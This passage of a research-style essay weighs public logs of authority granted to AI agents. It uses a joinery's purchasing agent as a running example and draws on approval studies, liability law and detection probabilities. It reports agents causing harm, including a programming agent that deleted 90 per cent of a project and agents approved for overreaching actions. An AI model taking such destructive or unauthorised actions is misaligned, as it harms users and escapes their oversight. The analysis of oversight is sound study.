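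Salerno and colleagues found that 57.9 per cent of respondents wanted audit logs or other lasting records, and one interviewee asked for a permanent place to see which permissions were active. But users may not read such records carefully. When agents displayed their reasoning, 42.1 per cent of respondents sometimes skipped or cut short their review because they were tired, short of time or overwhelmed by the amount of information.

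### Data that the agent does not need

People who read permission requests carefully can still grant too much if they trust the agent's view of what a job requires. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person made permission decisions in 20 scenarios, such as whether to share certain details with a travel-booking tool. Five of the scenarios included data the task didn't need.

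Participants shared unnecessary data 78.2 per cent of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38 per cent of the time when they recognised that it was not. The researchers had asked everyone about privacy at the start and had put a warning on each question, so people may be less careful in ordinary life. On the other hand, the scenarios were imaginary, so sharing someone's passport number had no real consequences.

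This kind of error is hard to spot in a grant log. Suppose a consent screen convinces the joinery's owner that the agent needs a fourth supplier. A month later, the owner reads the log and finds an entry they remember approving, for reasons that will probably still seem convincing. They won't notice the mistake unless they have learned something new about the supplier.

People were more cautious about finance than about entertainment. When Wu and colleagues let them choose to "always share" data without being asked again, they did so in 55.6 per cent of entertainment decisions but only 22.2 per cent of financial ones. Firms may therefore give purchasing agents narrower permissions than programmers give coding agents.

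### Reports of damaged files

Public complaints show the consequences of careless approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, the agent had done confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive. The rest demonstrated an attack or described a weakness.

The way users reviewed requests contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the agent was running with automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. A few had both problems. For example, a prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine even to a careful reader, but approving it runs whatever the file contains.

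In one case, a user of Cursor, another programming agent, switched off its protection against deletion so that it could clear out some duplicate files, then left the protection off. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. A list of active permissions might have reminded the user to switch the protection back on.

A later review would have come too late for many of the other incidents. Where the reports made the outcome clear, 40 per cent of the losses were permanent. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83 per cent of the reports that covered this, but that figure must be too high for agents in general, because people seldom report damage they haven't noticed. The reports also can't be used to estimate how often approval goes wrong, because nobody knows the total number of sessions they were drawn from.

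### How reviewing a grant differs from answering a prompt

An approval prompt interrupts the joinery's owner during a job, and clicking "allow" is the quickest way to get back to work. A log entry doesn't interrupt the job, so the owner can read it without hurry and see it alongside the agent's other permissions. If haste and repetition cause many of the bad approvals, people should judge a short list of permissions better than prompts.

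But a prompt guarantees some attention, because the agent waits until someone answers. Every tester who approved a dangerous command had it on the screen. The owner might never open the log, just as some people never review the apps connected to their Google accounts, so even a 13.6 per cent detection rate could be too high an estimate for the log.

Checking a log entry also differs from answering a prompt, when the owner decides whether the agent may do something now and can judge that from the task in hand. With a log entry, the owner has to remember whether they ever made a decision about it, because a thief's grant would never have appeared in a prompt. The experiment with false login notices, in which 22 per cent of people changed their password, is closer to that situation than any study of prompts.

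### Readable plans and broad permissions

Users rejected 39 per cent of plans but 3 per cent of prompts, and this is the best argument for logging grants. A plan describes a whole job in ordinary language, and there are far fewer plans than commands. A grant is similar, since it sets out what the agent may do over weeks or months. If people engage with plans because they are few and meaningful, they might engage with grants too.

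That is a reasonable guess, but the figures don't establish it. Developers may reject a plan because they prefer a different technical approach, and those developers might still miss excessive authority in it. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. Anthropic planted dangerous commands but hasn't reported planting a dangerous plan, so nobody knows how many users would have caught one.

Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of requests isn't enough. People under automated review saw 10 prompts instead of 18. Those 10 included all seven cases of overreach, so bad requests made up a larger share of what they saw. They still approved 46 per cent of the overreach, slightly more than the 40 per cent approved by people who saw every action. The reduction from 18 prompts to 10 is small compared with the hundreds a programmer may face. If shorter lists do help, it is probably because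 each item means more to the reader.

Programmers' habits suggest the opposite. A rule that lets an agent run any Python program would make a short log entry that is almost useless to a reader. Suppose the joinery's owner grew tired of requests and let the purchasing agent buy anything from anyone until further notice. The log would hold one entry, which the owner would recognise as genuine. The agent could order £50,000 of the wrong timber without exceeding its authority, and a thief who took control of the agent wouldn't need a new grant of authority.

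"Ask" rules would leave the log equally uninformative, because principals would make the real decisions when they answered the agent's prompts, which a grant log doesn't record. Such rules look cautious, and 31 of Yan's 35 rule-writers chose "ask" for spending money. A log would be both short and worth reading only if principals set definite limits, which neither the programmers nor Yan's participants usually did.

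Offering people narrower permissions might change that. In an experiment with 16 people, Li, Khabra and colleagues compared ordinary prompts with ConLeash, which offers limited standing permissions, such as searching only one folder. People gave standing permission in 46.3 per cent of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3 per cent with ordinary prompts, where the only standing option was to allow everything the tool could do. So even with ordinary prompts, people didn't always choose the broadest permission available. The sample was tiny and everyone in it already used agents, but the result suggests that some of the broad permissions in Claude Code exist because narrower ones are too much trouble to write.

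### An experiment with planted grants

A direct test would be to plant unauthorised grants in a log and count how many people report them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study that could serve as a partial model. It assigned 80 volunteers to four interfaces, 20 to each, and had everyone make 12 approval decisions. Two of the interfaces contained the same facts, arranged by time in one and by their combined consequences in the other, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the information is organised. But participants were judging an agent's proposed actions, so a study of grants would also need a delay and a reason for participants to forget.

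Such a study could recruit owners of small firms who already use agents and follow them for three months. Each owner would agree beforehand to occasional, harmless test entries without knowing when they would come or what they would look like. The researchers would randomly vary three things:

- **Length.** Some owners would have two or three grants to review and others would have 50.
- **Breadth.** Some logs would hold grants with named suppliers and spending limits, and others would hold open-ended permissions.
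- **Timing.** Some owners would receive an alert for each new entry, and others would receive a monthly list.

The planted entries should include a copy of a real grant, altered to add one supplier or raise the limit, to test whether owners read the terms. They should also include a grant for an agent the firm has never used, to test whether owners notice anything at all. The main result would be the share of planted entries that owners reported before the agent could have spent the money. The researchers should also count the genuine grants that owners cancelled by mistake, because someone who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

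The study would need to be fairly large. If owners reported 14 per cent of planted entries in one group and 39 per cent in another, about 45 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a difference between 14 and 22 per cent would take about 360 people per group. Both estimates assume one planted entry per person.

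If owners were good at spotting the planted entries in short logs of limited grants, but not in short logs of open-ended ones, a grant log could work if owners set real limits. If they missed most of the planted entries even in a short log with clear limits, making the log easier to read would not be enough, and someone else would have to monitor it for them.

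## Who would watch if the principal does not?

If a principal doesn't read the log of authority grants, monitoring services, banks, researchers and others could. Many have more time and better tools than the joinery's owner, but none knows what the owner agreed to, so they can usually only pick out a suspicious grant and ask the owner about it. Banks already do this when someone misuses a customer's account, and the rules on who pays for fraud give them a reason to.

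### The principal's private knowledge

Outsiders could suspect the 1.1.1.1 certificates because they carried test names and came from an unexpected issuer, but a forged agent grant may look ordinary. The false entry in the joinery's name raised the spending limits tenfold. A stranger might query that, but a firm that had just won a large contract could make the same change. A careful thief would ask for less, perhaps a £400 limit and one new supplier with a plausible name.

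Suppose a log gains 1.1 million grants a day, and one in 100,000 is unauthorised. Software that caught 90 per cent of the unauthorised grants and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the genuine ones would find about 10 unauthorised grants a day among 11,000 false alarms. Revoking grants on that evidence would be unsafe, but asking each principal about them would be reasonable, because a firm that renewed one grant four times a year would get a needless question about once in 25 years. I invented these error rates, and 1 per cent may be too hopeful, since firms' needs vary widely.

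Outsiders can judge more for themselves if the principal publishes its rules in advance. Domain owners can do this with a DNS record that names the certificate authorities allowed to issue certificates for the domain. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024) collected more than 5.4 million logged certificates over two weeks and checked them against these records without asking any owner. The check is imperfect because an owner may change the record after a certificate is issued but before it appears in the logs.

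The joinery could likewise announce that its agents never place orders above £500. Anyone reading the log could then see that a £5,000 limit was wrong, but the thief's £400 grant would still look valid.

### The candidates compared

| Watcher | What it can see | Can it recognise an unauthorised grant? | What it gains by looking | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring service | Log entries in its customer's name | Only by asking the customer or using a list the customer supplies | Fees, or customers for its other products | Its customers may never learn of an alert it failed to send |
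| Platform that issues the grant | The login, device and consent screen behind the grant | Sometimes, if a thief used a stolen password; rarely, if its own staff made the mistake | Fewer complaints and fraud claims | It may have to admit its own error, and it may want to exclude rivals' agents |
| Relying party, such as a bank or shop | The grant and the payment or order | It can become suspicious and ask | It avoids losses it would have to bear | A shop wants the sale, and a bank may prefer to call a payment authorised |
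| Independent researcher | Public entries | Only if something about the entry is odd | Reputation, publications and bug bounties | Striking cases bring more credit than ordinary ones |
| Auditor | The issuer's records and procedures | It can find missing evidence of consent, but may not detect faked consent | Fees | The issuer usually pays |
| Insurer | Claims, and records that its policy lets it inspect | Mostly after a loss | Fewer payouts | It saves money by blaming the customer |
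| Regulator | Complaints, and records it can demand | Mostly after an investigation | Better compliance with the law | It may be under pressure to help the industry grow |
| Principal's own software | The log and the principal's records | Yes, if the records are complete | Its supplier earns a fee | The supplier may also sell the agent |

### Monitoring services and issuing platforms

The designers of CT did not rely on every domain owner to read the logs. Eskandarian and colleagues assumed that web hosts, content-delivery networks (companies that serve websites from many locations) and CAs would monitor the logs for their clients. These companies have some of the client's private knowledge. Cloudflare, for example, knows which certificates it ordered itself, so it can leave them out of its alerts.

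A CA would be in a weaker position because it would be checking its own work. If an employee recorded a request that the customer never made, the CA's records would match the false certificate. The platform that issues authority grants would have the same problem if a clerk added a zero to the joinery's limits.

The platform has a better chance of catching a thief because it could notice signs that the log would not record, such as a grant approved from an unfamiliar device, in the middle of the night, two seconds after the consent screen appeared. But a platform that reports a false grant also reveals that it issued one. Symantec failed to find test certificates that outsiders found within minutes, which suggests that an issuer's own checks are not enough, whether because of poor incentives or carelessness.

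A platform may also have commercial reasons for treating an agent as suspicious. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses a theoretical model to examine who should decide whether a user's agent may operate the user's account. If the platform decides, it can protect users from unsafe agents but also shut out agents that threaten its business. Users and agent developers then invest less, because the platform could block an agent after they had built their work around it. If the user decides, the agent's developer may spend too little on safety, because other people bear some of the harm.

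Zhang and Xu propose requiring platforms to admit agents that meet verifiable standards, including explicit authorisation and a way for the user to revoke it. Platforms could still refuse other agents. Their simulations illustrate the argument but don't estimate how any real platform behaves. Applied to a grant log, the proposal would make it harder for a platform to block a competitor's agent and call this fraud prevention. The platform would still have to judge whether the joinery's owner or a thief had clicked "allow".

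### How victims learn of identity theft

Identity theft offers the best evidence that others detect misuse when the victim doesn't. *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023) reports a US government survey that asked victims how they had discovered the most recent theft. An estimated 23.9 million people aged 16 or older had been victims in the previous year. For about 21.5 million, the thief had misused an existing account. For the other 2.4 million, the thief had used their details only to open a new account or commit other fraud, such as claiming government benefits.

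| How the victim found out | Existing account misused | New account or other fraud |
|---|---|---|
| A bank or other financial institution reported suspicious activity | 26.8% | 4.4% |
| Another company or an agency told the victim | 7.2% | 47.6% |
| The victim noticed false charges or missing money | 31.3% | 2.4% |
| Family or friends told the victim | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| The victim received a bill or a call about an unpaid one | 2.8% | 5.6% |
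| A credit report or credit monitoring service showed it | 1.3% | 4.8% |

A bank can compare a new payment with years of earlier ones. When a payment looks wrong, it can ask the customer, who knows whether they made it. Customers also look at their accounts for other reasons, such as checking their balance, and notice false charges when they do. The joinery's owner would have no such reason to look at a log of authority grants.

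When a fraudster opens a new account in someone's name, the bank has no account history to check for unusual activity, and the victim gets no statements. Very few of these victims discovered the fraud by noticing a charge. Nearly half learned of it from a company or agency other than a financial institution. The survey's summary doesn't show how long that took, but the company may already have been trying to collect a debt.

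A false grant of authority to an agent could resemble either kind of theft. If the agent paid from the joinery's usual bank account, the bank could compare the agent's payment orders with earlier ones. If a thief used the joinery's name to open accounts with new suppliers, the owner might not find out until an invoice arrived.

Credit reports and monitoring services alerted only 4.8 per cent of the victims of new accounts and other fraud, although credit monitoring is meant to catch fraudulent new accounts. Many victims probably had no such service, and monitoring can't detect every kind of fraud in the group, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the services work for subscribers. The survey also leaves out people who hadn't yet discovered the theft, so it can't show what share of fraud goes undetected.

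### Banks and shops that rely on a grant

Banks and shops see how the agent uses its authority, which the log doesn't show. A timber merchant could notice that the joinery's latest order was going to an address in another city, and phone the owner on a number it already had before sending the timber.

Some payment systems give shops more to check. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which requires signed records of what the consumer wants the agent to buy and what is in the basket. A shop can compare the two and refuse an order that goes beyond the consumer's instructions. This would catch an agent that had misread its task or been tampered with, but not a thief who had signed the instructions with a stolen key.

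The shop also has a reason not to look too closely, because it makes money only if it accepts the order. Making the shop bear the loss from a false grant would change that. But if a rule protected any shop that had checked the log, phoning the principal would seem unnecessary.

### Who reads certificate logs

Many strangers read certificate logs, often within minutes of a new entry. For *Uninvited Guests*, Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis obtained 4,657 certificates for previously unused web addresses over ten weeks from November 2021. Each address contained random characters, so visitors could have learned of it only from the logs. The sites received 1.5 million requests from 31,898 IP addresses. The first visit came an average of 5.9 minutes after the certificate was registered, and sometimes after only 12 seconds.

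Most of the visitors went only to sites with a well-known brand in their names, such as "paypal-reviews". Nearly 80 per cent of the visitors to these sites made one request and didn't return. Kondracki and colleagues think many belonged to organisations that look for phishing sites, which imitate a company to steal its customers' passwords. That work is useful, but it differs from checking for misissuance, because someone looking for imitations of PayPal would have no reason to query a certificate for PayPal's real domain.

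Other readers were hostile. The researchers grouped visitors by the files they requested and found that 105 of the 539 groups had made at least one malicious request, such as an attempt to extract data or exploit a known weakness. They also recorded 675 addresses trying to log in to services on their computers. Only 272 addresses, or less than 1 per cent, made web requests that matched a list of known attacks, but hostile readers may have held back because every site displayed a page explaining the study.

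The experiment showed that software reads new log entries within minutes, but it could detect only readers who visited the sites. A domain owner or a monitoring service can check the names in a log without visiting anything, so the results don't measure how many people were looking for misissued certificates. The rogue certificates for jabber.ru and 1.1.1.1 probably had many readers in the months before anyone reported them, but those readers were looking for something else or didn't know which certificates the owners had ordered.

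Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues had earlier used similar bait in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (2018), and found that attackers were choosing targets from the logs within minutes. Hicks notes that the logs let an attacker find new and possibly vulnerable services without searching the whole internet. APNIC's *Certifiably vulnerable* (2023), an article by a researcher who studied the problem, explains that even routine renewals help attackers judge whether anyone is maintaining a site.

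Thieves could learn more from a public log of agents' authority, including which firms let their agents spend the most and when the joinery's grant was due to expire. A fake renewal notice sent that week would look convincing. Cryptographic commitments would hide the terms from thieves, but also from independent researchers.

### Auditors, insurers and regulators

Certificate authorities already have outside auditors, and Treitz notes that those at the top of the chain of trust are audited every year. An auditor of a platform that issued grants could sample the grants and ask for evidence that the principal had approved each one. This should expose a clerk who created grants without any request. It would help less against a thief with the owner's password, because the platform's records would show a normal login and a click on "allow". Like a yearly access review, a yearly audit would also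 come too late for most 90-day grants.

An insurer has a reason to reduce the number of false grants even if it doesn't recognise each one. It can charge more for open-ended grants, or refuse to cover a firm that has no alerts. According to Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*, a second-hand account, American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by AI agents registered on its network. If so, it is acting something like an insurer and has a good reason to watch, because it will lose money on each mistaken purchase it fails to stop. But the promise concerns errors by genuine agents, and it isn't clear that it would cover an agent the customer never authorised.

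Regulators can demand records that nobody else can see and compare complaints from thousands of people, but they depend on those complaints reaching them. Harrell and Thompson found that 67 per cent of identity-theft victims contacted a bank or credit card company, while only about 7 per cent reported the theft to the police. A bank is therefore likely to see a pattern long before the authorities do.

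US regulators have also shown little interest in writing new rules for agents. As of November 2026, Chargeflow, a payments-software company, had found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the federal consumer finance regulator. It also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on agents. He added that audit trails show what really happened, which suggests regulators would be more likely to use a grant log after a loss than to watch it beforehand.

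### Software acting for the principal

Software acting for the joinery could compare the log with the firm's records. If the owner had recorded approval for three suppliers and orders of up to £500, the software would detect a fourth supplier or a higher limit as soon as the entry appeared. No other candidate in the table could have access to most of the principal's private information.

The program would have access only to what the owner had recorded, though. If the owner agreed to a higher limit over the phone, it would raise a false alarm. If it inferred the owner's wishes from emails and past orders, it could make the same mistake as Claude Code's automated check, which sometimes treated a vague request as consent.

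The program also needs some independence from what it checks. A purchasing agent shouldn't be alone in reviewing its own grants, since a thief who took control of it could make it approve them. The thief could also defeat the check if the stolen password opens the joinery's record of approvals. A company that sells both the agent and the checking software may be slow to report that its agent has too much authority.

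### Losses and the duty to read bank statements

The law on forged cheques gives bank customers a financial reason to check their statements. Most US states have adopted some version of section 4-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on business transactions. The Hawaii State Legislature's version, *Customer's duty to discover and report unauthorized signature or alteration*, requires customers to examine a statement with reasonable promptness once the bank sends it or makes it available, and to report any forgery they should have discovered.

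A bank customer who doesn't report a forgery promptly can lose the right to recover some of the money. The customer generally bears the loss from later forgeries by the same wrongdoer if the bank paid in good faith after the customer had had a reasonable time, of at most 30 days, to report the first one. The customer can also lose the claim for an earlier forgery, but only if the bank proves that the delay caused the bank a loss. If the bank was careless too, the two share the loss according to how far each contributed. After a year, even a careful customer can no longer recover anything for a forgery of their own signature.

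Regulation E, the main US rule on electronic payments from consumers' accounts, is gentler. Someone who loses a card is liable for at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the loss, and usually for at most $500 if they take longer. A separate rule covers false payments that appear on a statement. According to Wolters Kluwer's compliance guide *Consumer's Liability for Unauthorized Transfers*, a consumer who doesn't report one within 60 days is liable for later payments made before they report it, if the bank can show that a timely report would have let it stop them. There is no cap on that amount.

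Suppose a statement sent on 1 March shows a false payment of $1,000 from February. The thief takes another $1,000 on the 15th of each month, and the customer reports it on 1 July. If the bank wasn't careless and no card was lost or stolen, the losses would usually fall as follows:

| | Forged cheques, with the full 30 days allowed | Electronic payments under Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report ends | 31 March | 30 April |
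| Bank bears | February and March: $2,000 | February, March and April: $3,000 |
| Customer bears | April, May and June: $3,000 | May and June: $2,000 |

Both rules leave the early losses with the bank, so the bank has a reason to stop the first payment and the customer has a reason to stop later ones. But these rules would give a principal little reason to watch for a theft that was over in minutes, because there would be no later losses to bear.

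### Payments by an agent that the customer did appoint

Bankers and lawyers disagree about how Regulation E applies to AI agents. If a customer gives someone a card or password and that person spends more than agreed, the customer is normally liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, applies the same rule to AI agents and considers the question largely settled between users and their banks. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats it as open, asking whether authorising an agent counts as handing over a card or password and what happens if someone takes control of the agent. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that AI agents could greatly increase what banks have to pay.

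The answer affects who would watch, because banks have less reason to look for agents' mistakes if customers bear the cost. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks and so has an interest in the outcome, acknowledges that customers could face costly losses. It also points out that the major card networks voluntarily protect cardholders from all liability for unauthorised payments. Agents may move some spending to cheaper systems, such as those based on cryptocurrency, where the networks' promises and Regulation E may not apply. Without those protections, the bank would lose its incentive to phone the customer.

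A grant that the customer never made should be an easier case. The customer didn't hand anything to the agent, and the exception for people who share a card or password doesn't apply if a thief obtained it by fraud or robbery. The bank must also prove that the payment was authorised. But a valid entry in a grant log might look like proof, and the customer would then need a way to show that it was false.

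### Could a principal be held to a grant it never made?

Shops and suppliers would turn to the law of agency, which determines when one person's acts bind another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes two main kinds of authority. Actual authority comes from the principal. Ostensible authority, often called apparent authority, arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead someone else to believe the agent may act, and that person reasonably relies on it. If an agent has either kind and says whom it represents, the resulting contract binds the principal, according to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025).

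A grant made by a thief gives the agent no actual authority. It doesn't obviously give ostensible authority either, because the thief or the platform, not the joinery, made the statement in the log. The joinery could argue that the agent was never its agent, and the timber merchant would then have to point to something the joinery had said or done.

If the joinery had told its suppliers to accept any agent listed under its name in the log, the merchant could say that it had relied on the joinery's own words. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that verifiable records of delegation would reduce the need to rely on apparent authority. That should be true of genuine grants, but a signed and logged record of a false grant could help the merchant by making its mistake look reasonable.

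Ratification is another possible argument. A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards, expressly or through conduct such as keeping the goods. If the joinery used the timber after learning how it had been ordered, it would probably have to pay. But ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts, and an owner who never opened the log wouldn't have that knowledge.

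Estoppel, which prevents people from denying something they have let others rely on, is the closest fit for an owner who stayed silent. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, a person can be liable for carelessly causing a false belief that someone is their agent. They can also be liable if they know that others hold such a belief and might act on it, but don't take reasonable steps to correct it. An owner who read an alert about the false grant and did nothing would risk liability. Merely ignoring a public log seems insufficient, because the owner neither created the false entry nor knew that anyone believed it.

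No court has had a public grant log to rule on, so this is a prediction. The outcome could also depend on contracts. The platform's terms might require the joinery to check the log every month and accept whatever it didn't dispute. Some bank contracts already work this way. An account agreement can shorten the one-year limit for reporting a forged cheque to as little as 30 days (LexisNexis, 2018).

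Rules that base liability on what an owner knew could give firms a reason not to watch. An owner who signs up for alerts is more likely to know about a false grant, or to have trouble denying it, than one who never signs up. A duty that applied to everyone would avoid this problem, but it would make people liable even if they had never heard of the log.

Agency law can also make an agent pay for unauthorized spending, but this remedy doesn't work well for software. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), an agent who overspends by $50 has to pay the $50. An AI agent has no money of its own, so either the principal, the shop, or the company that supplied the agent has to bear the loss.

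### Should consumers bear the loss if they do not look?

The best argument for putting the burden on consumers is that only they know what they agreed to. The official comments on the cheque rule similarly say that customers have little excuse for failing to spot a forgery of their own signature. They add that a prompt report stops the wrongdoer from doing it again. A reporting deadline would also limit false claims. Without one, someone who regretted a purchase could wait for months and then deny having authorised the agent. Banks and shops would pass the cost on to everyone else.

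The same comments contain a good argument against it. An older version of the rule gave customers one year to report a forgery of their own signature and three years to report a forged endorsement. The comments explain that the deadline was longer for endorsements because these are signed by whoever receives the cheque, and customers don't know what those signatures look like. An agent's grant may have ten terms, and people often forget what they have authorised, as the survey of Google users showed.

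Consumers also seem unlikely to respond by watching, since few people acted on false login notices or signed up for free property alerts. A penalty might make some of them more careful, but only if they knew about it. For the rest, the rule would move the loss from a platform that could improve its checks to a person who had never opened the log. The platform would then have less reason to catch false grants before issuing them.

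Regulation E already protects consumers from some of these burdens. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, says in its official interpretation that no agreement can make a consumer liable for more than the regulation allows. Banks must also give consumers extra time for reasons such as a hospital stay or extended travel, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a guide for banks. A rule that bound consumers to every grant they failed to dispute would be much harsher.

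The case against such a duty seems stronger for consumers. A limited duty would be fairer for large firms, which can keep a list of the grants they make and pay someone to check it. The duty should begin only when the firm receives a clear notice, and the firm should bear only later losses that a prompt report would have prevented. The joinery has little more time to read a log than a household does, but Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts, so the joinery would have to rely on its contracts for protection.

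## How much watching is enough?

A log of authority grants could protect people who never read it. Suppose a platform issued false grants in the names of 100 firms chosen at random, and only one firm in ten had a monitor. Somebody would probably notice, and the platform could lose all its customers. But the average victim's chance of catching the false grant in its own name could be as low as 3 per cent. Monitoring by a few firms may therefore be enough to deter a dishonest platform but do little to help an individual firm catch a false grant.

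### The case for a few alert principals

Transparency logs rely on fear of exposure. According to a Stanford lecture on logs of encryption keys, detection might be enough because a user who catches a provider cheating can warn the others, and providers generally care about their reputation. Melara, Blankstein and colleagues (2015) make the same assumption in *CONIKS*, their design for a log of the keys that people use for private messages. A provider that secretly replaced a user's key could read messages meant for that user, but it would risk a public complaint each time.

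Those risks add up quickly. If Chrome audits each certificate with probability p, and an attacker sends rogue certificates to n users whose browsers take part, Treitz gives the chance of detection as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Melara and colleagues make a similar calculation for a provider that shows two users different versions of its log. If each user compares their version with those of five auditors chosen at random, at least one user will catch the provider 99.9 per cent of the time. Even if a tenth of the auditors are helping the provider, at least one user will still catch it 99.7 per cent of the time.

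An attacker who attacks everyone also can't concentrate on the weakest target. *Where Do All the Attacks Go? (2011)* argues that mass attacks have to be profitable on average, so the attacker faces the combined effort of all the users. An issuer has even more reason for caution, because it could lose the trust its business depends on after one proven fraud, as Symantec found.

### The chance of catching one false grant

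For a grant that has entered the log, the chance that its principal catches it is:

p = w × c × r × a

- w is the share of principals with a monitor.
- c is completeness, here the chance that the monitor returns the grant.
- r is the chance that the principal recognises the grant as unauthorised.
- a is the chance that the principal then acts in time.

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of principals have a monitor, the monitor returns 85 per cent of the relevant grants, and principals recognise half of the false ones and act in time on 80 per cent of those they recognise. Then p = 0.10 × 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.034, or 3.4 per cent.

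If an issuer wrongs 100 randomly chosen principals, the chance that at least one of them catches it is 1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰, or about 97 per cent. With 20 victims, the chance is about 50 per cent. On average, only three or four of the 100 victims would catch the grant in their own name. The others would benefit only if a complaint led the platform to search for similar grants and revoke them.

The 3.4 per cent is also an average of two groups. Principals with a monitor have a 34 per cent chance of catching a false grant, and those without one have no chance. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots (2017)* draws a similar distinction between the individual and the group in elections. A voter who makes certain checks can be assured that nobody changed her vote, but many voters must make them to provide good evidence that the overall result is correct.

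### When the victims' chances are linked

The 97 per cent figure optimistically assumes that each victim's chance of noticing is independent of the others'. Many principals would use the same monitoring service, and a fault in it that hid one false grant could hide them all. The false grants might also share a convincing description, such as "routine renewal", that fooled everyone who read it.

The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the second row, which is based on real evidence. In that row, 3 per cent of principals watch, roughly the share of property titles covered by HM Land Registry's alerts, and 22 per cent of those who receive an alert respond, as in the login experiment.

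| Assumption | Average victim's chance of catching the grant | Chance that at least one of 100 victims does |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.4% | 97% |
| 3% watch, and 22% of those alerted respond | 0.6% | 43% |
| One service serves everyone and misses all the false grants or none | 3.4% | 84% |
| Either every reader could recognise the false grants or none could | 3.4% | 50% |
| The issuer avoids nine-tenths of the watchers | 0.4% | 31% |
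| The issuer avoids all the watchers | 0% | 0% |

In the fourth row, there is a 50 per cent chance that the grants are convincing enough to fool everybody, in which case adding more victims doesn't help. The average victim's chance of detecting the grants is unchanged, so a study that measured only individual detection would not show the difference.

One complaint may also not be enough to expose an issuer. Customers forget what they agreed to, and the platform could reasonably suspect that the customer who complained had forgotten too. If nobody investigated until three victims had complained, the chance of an investigation in the original example would fall from 97 to 66 per cent.

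Voting machines raise the same problem. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling place for 241 participants, with machines that changed one choice on every printed ballot. Without prompting, 40 per cent looked over their ballot and 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong. The ballots recorded choices made minutes earlier, which should be easier to check than a month-old grant of authority.

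Bernhard and colleagues also calculate how many complaints a stolen election would produce. If the margin is 1 per cent and each polling place has 1,000 voters, an attacker has to change about five votes at each place, plus enough to replace any that voters correct. If voters correct 20 per cent of the altered ballots, each polling place receives an average of 1.25 complaints, which officials could easily attribute to voters' mistakes. At the 6.6 per cent reporting rate, there would be about one complaint for every three polling places. Somebody would have to collect the complaints centrally to see a pattern, as they would with complaints about a grant log.

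### Choosing victims who do not watch

The last two rows of the table show what happens when an attacker can tell who is watching. *Phrase-Verified Voting (2021)*, which describes a voting method for small groups, warns that an attacker who knew a particular voter wouldn't check, and could identify that voter's entry, could try to alter it undetected. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting (2026)* models a larger attack, in which the attacker has to change 200,000 votes and collects ones that seem to belong to people unlikely to check by hand. The remaining danger to the attacker is people who check but whose votes the attacker can't identify.

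A platform that both issued grants and sent the alerts would have a list of the customers who had turned them on, so it might know exactly who was watching. A thief who had broken into the joinery's email could search it for old alerts to see whether the joinery was watching. In the example, even a thief with no information would pick a non-watcher nine times out of ten.

Finding a victim worth robbing is hard. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that attackers have to make a profit after covering the cost of failed attacks. If one person in 10,000 is a worthwhile target and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else. Many technically possible attacks are therefore never profitable.

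Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that targeted attacks need value to be visible and concentrated in a few people. The spending limits in a public grant log could show attackers who is worth targeting. Cheap language models weaken Herley's argument further, since they can do much of the tailoring for each victim. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) judged some such attacks still too expensive to run widely, but expected the incentive to grow as prices fell.

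### Free riding on other people's monitoring

A firm that watches the log pays to do so, but the issuer's fear of exposure protects every firm it might otherwise wrong. Firms that don't watch can therefore benefit from monitoring that others pay for, which economists call free riding.

The best evidence of this effect comes from car theft. Lojack is a hidden device that helps the police recover stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it doesn't make a particular car less likely to be stolen, but it makes stealing cars in general riskier. *NBER's Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary of research by Ayres and Levitt, reports that car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston and 35 per cent in Newark after Lojack arrived, though other things may have contributed. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt explain why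 any deterrence would benefit everyone, and warn that visible precautions, such as barbed wire, may shift crime to people without them.

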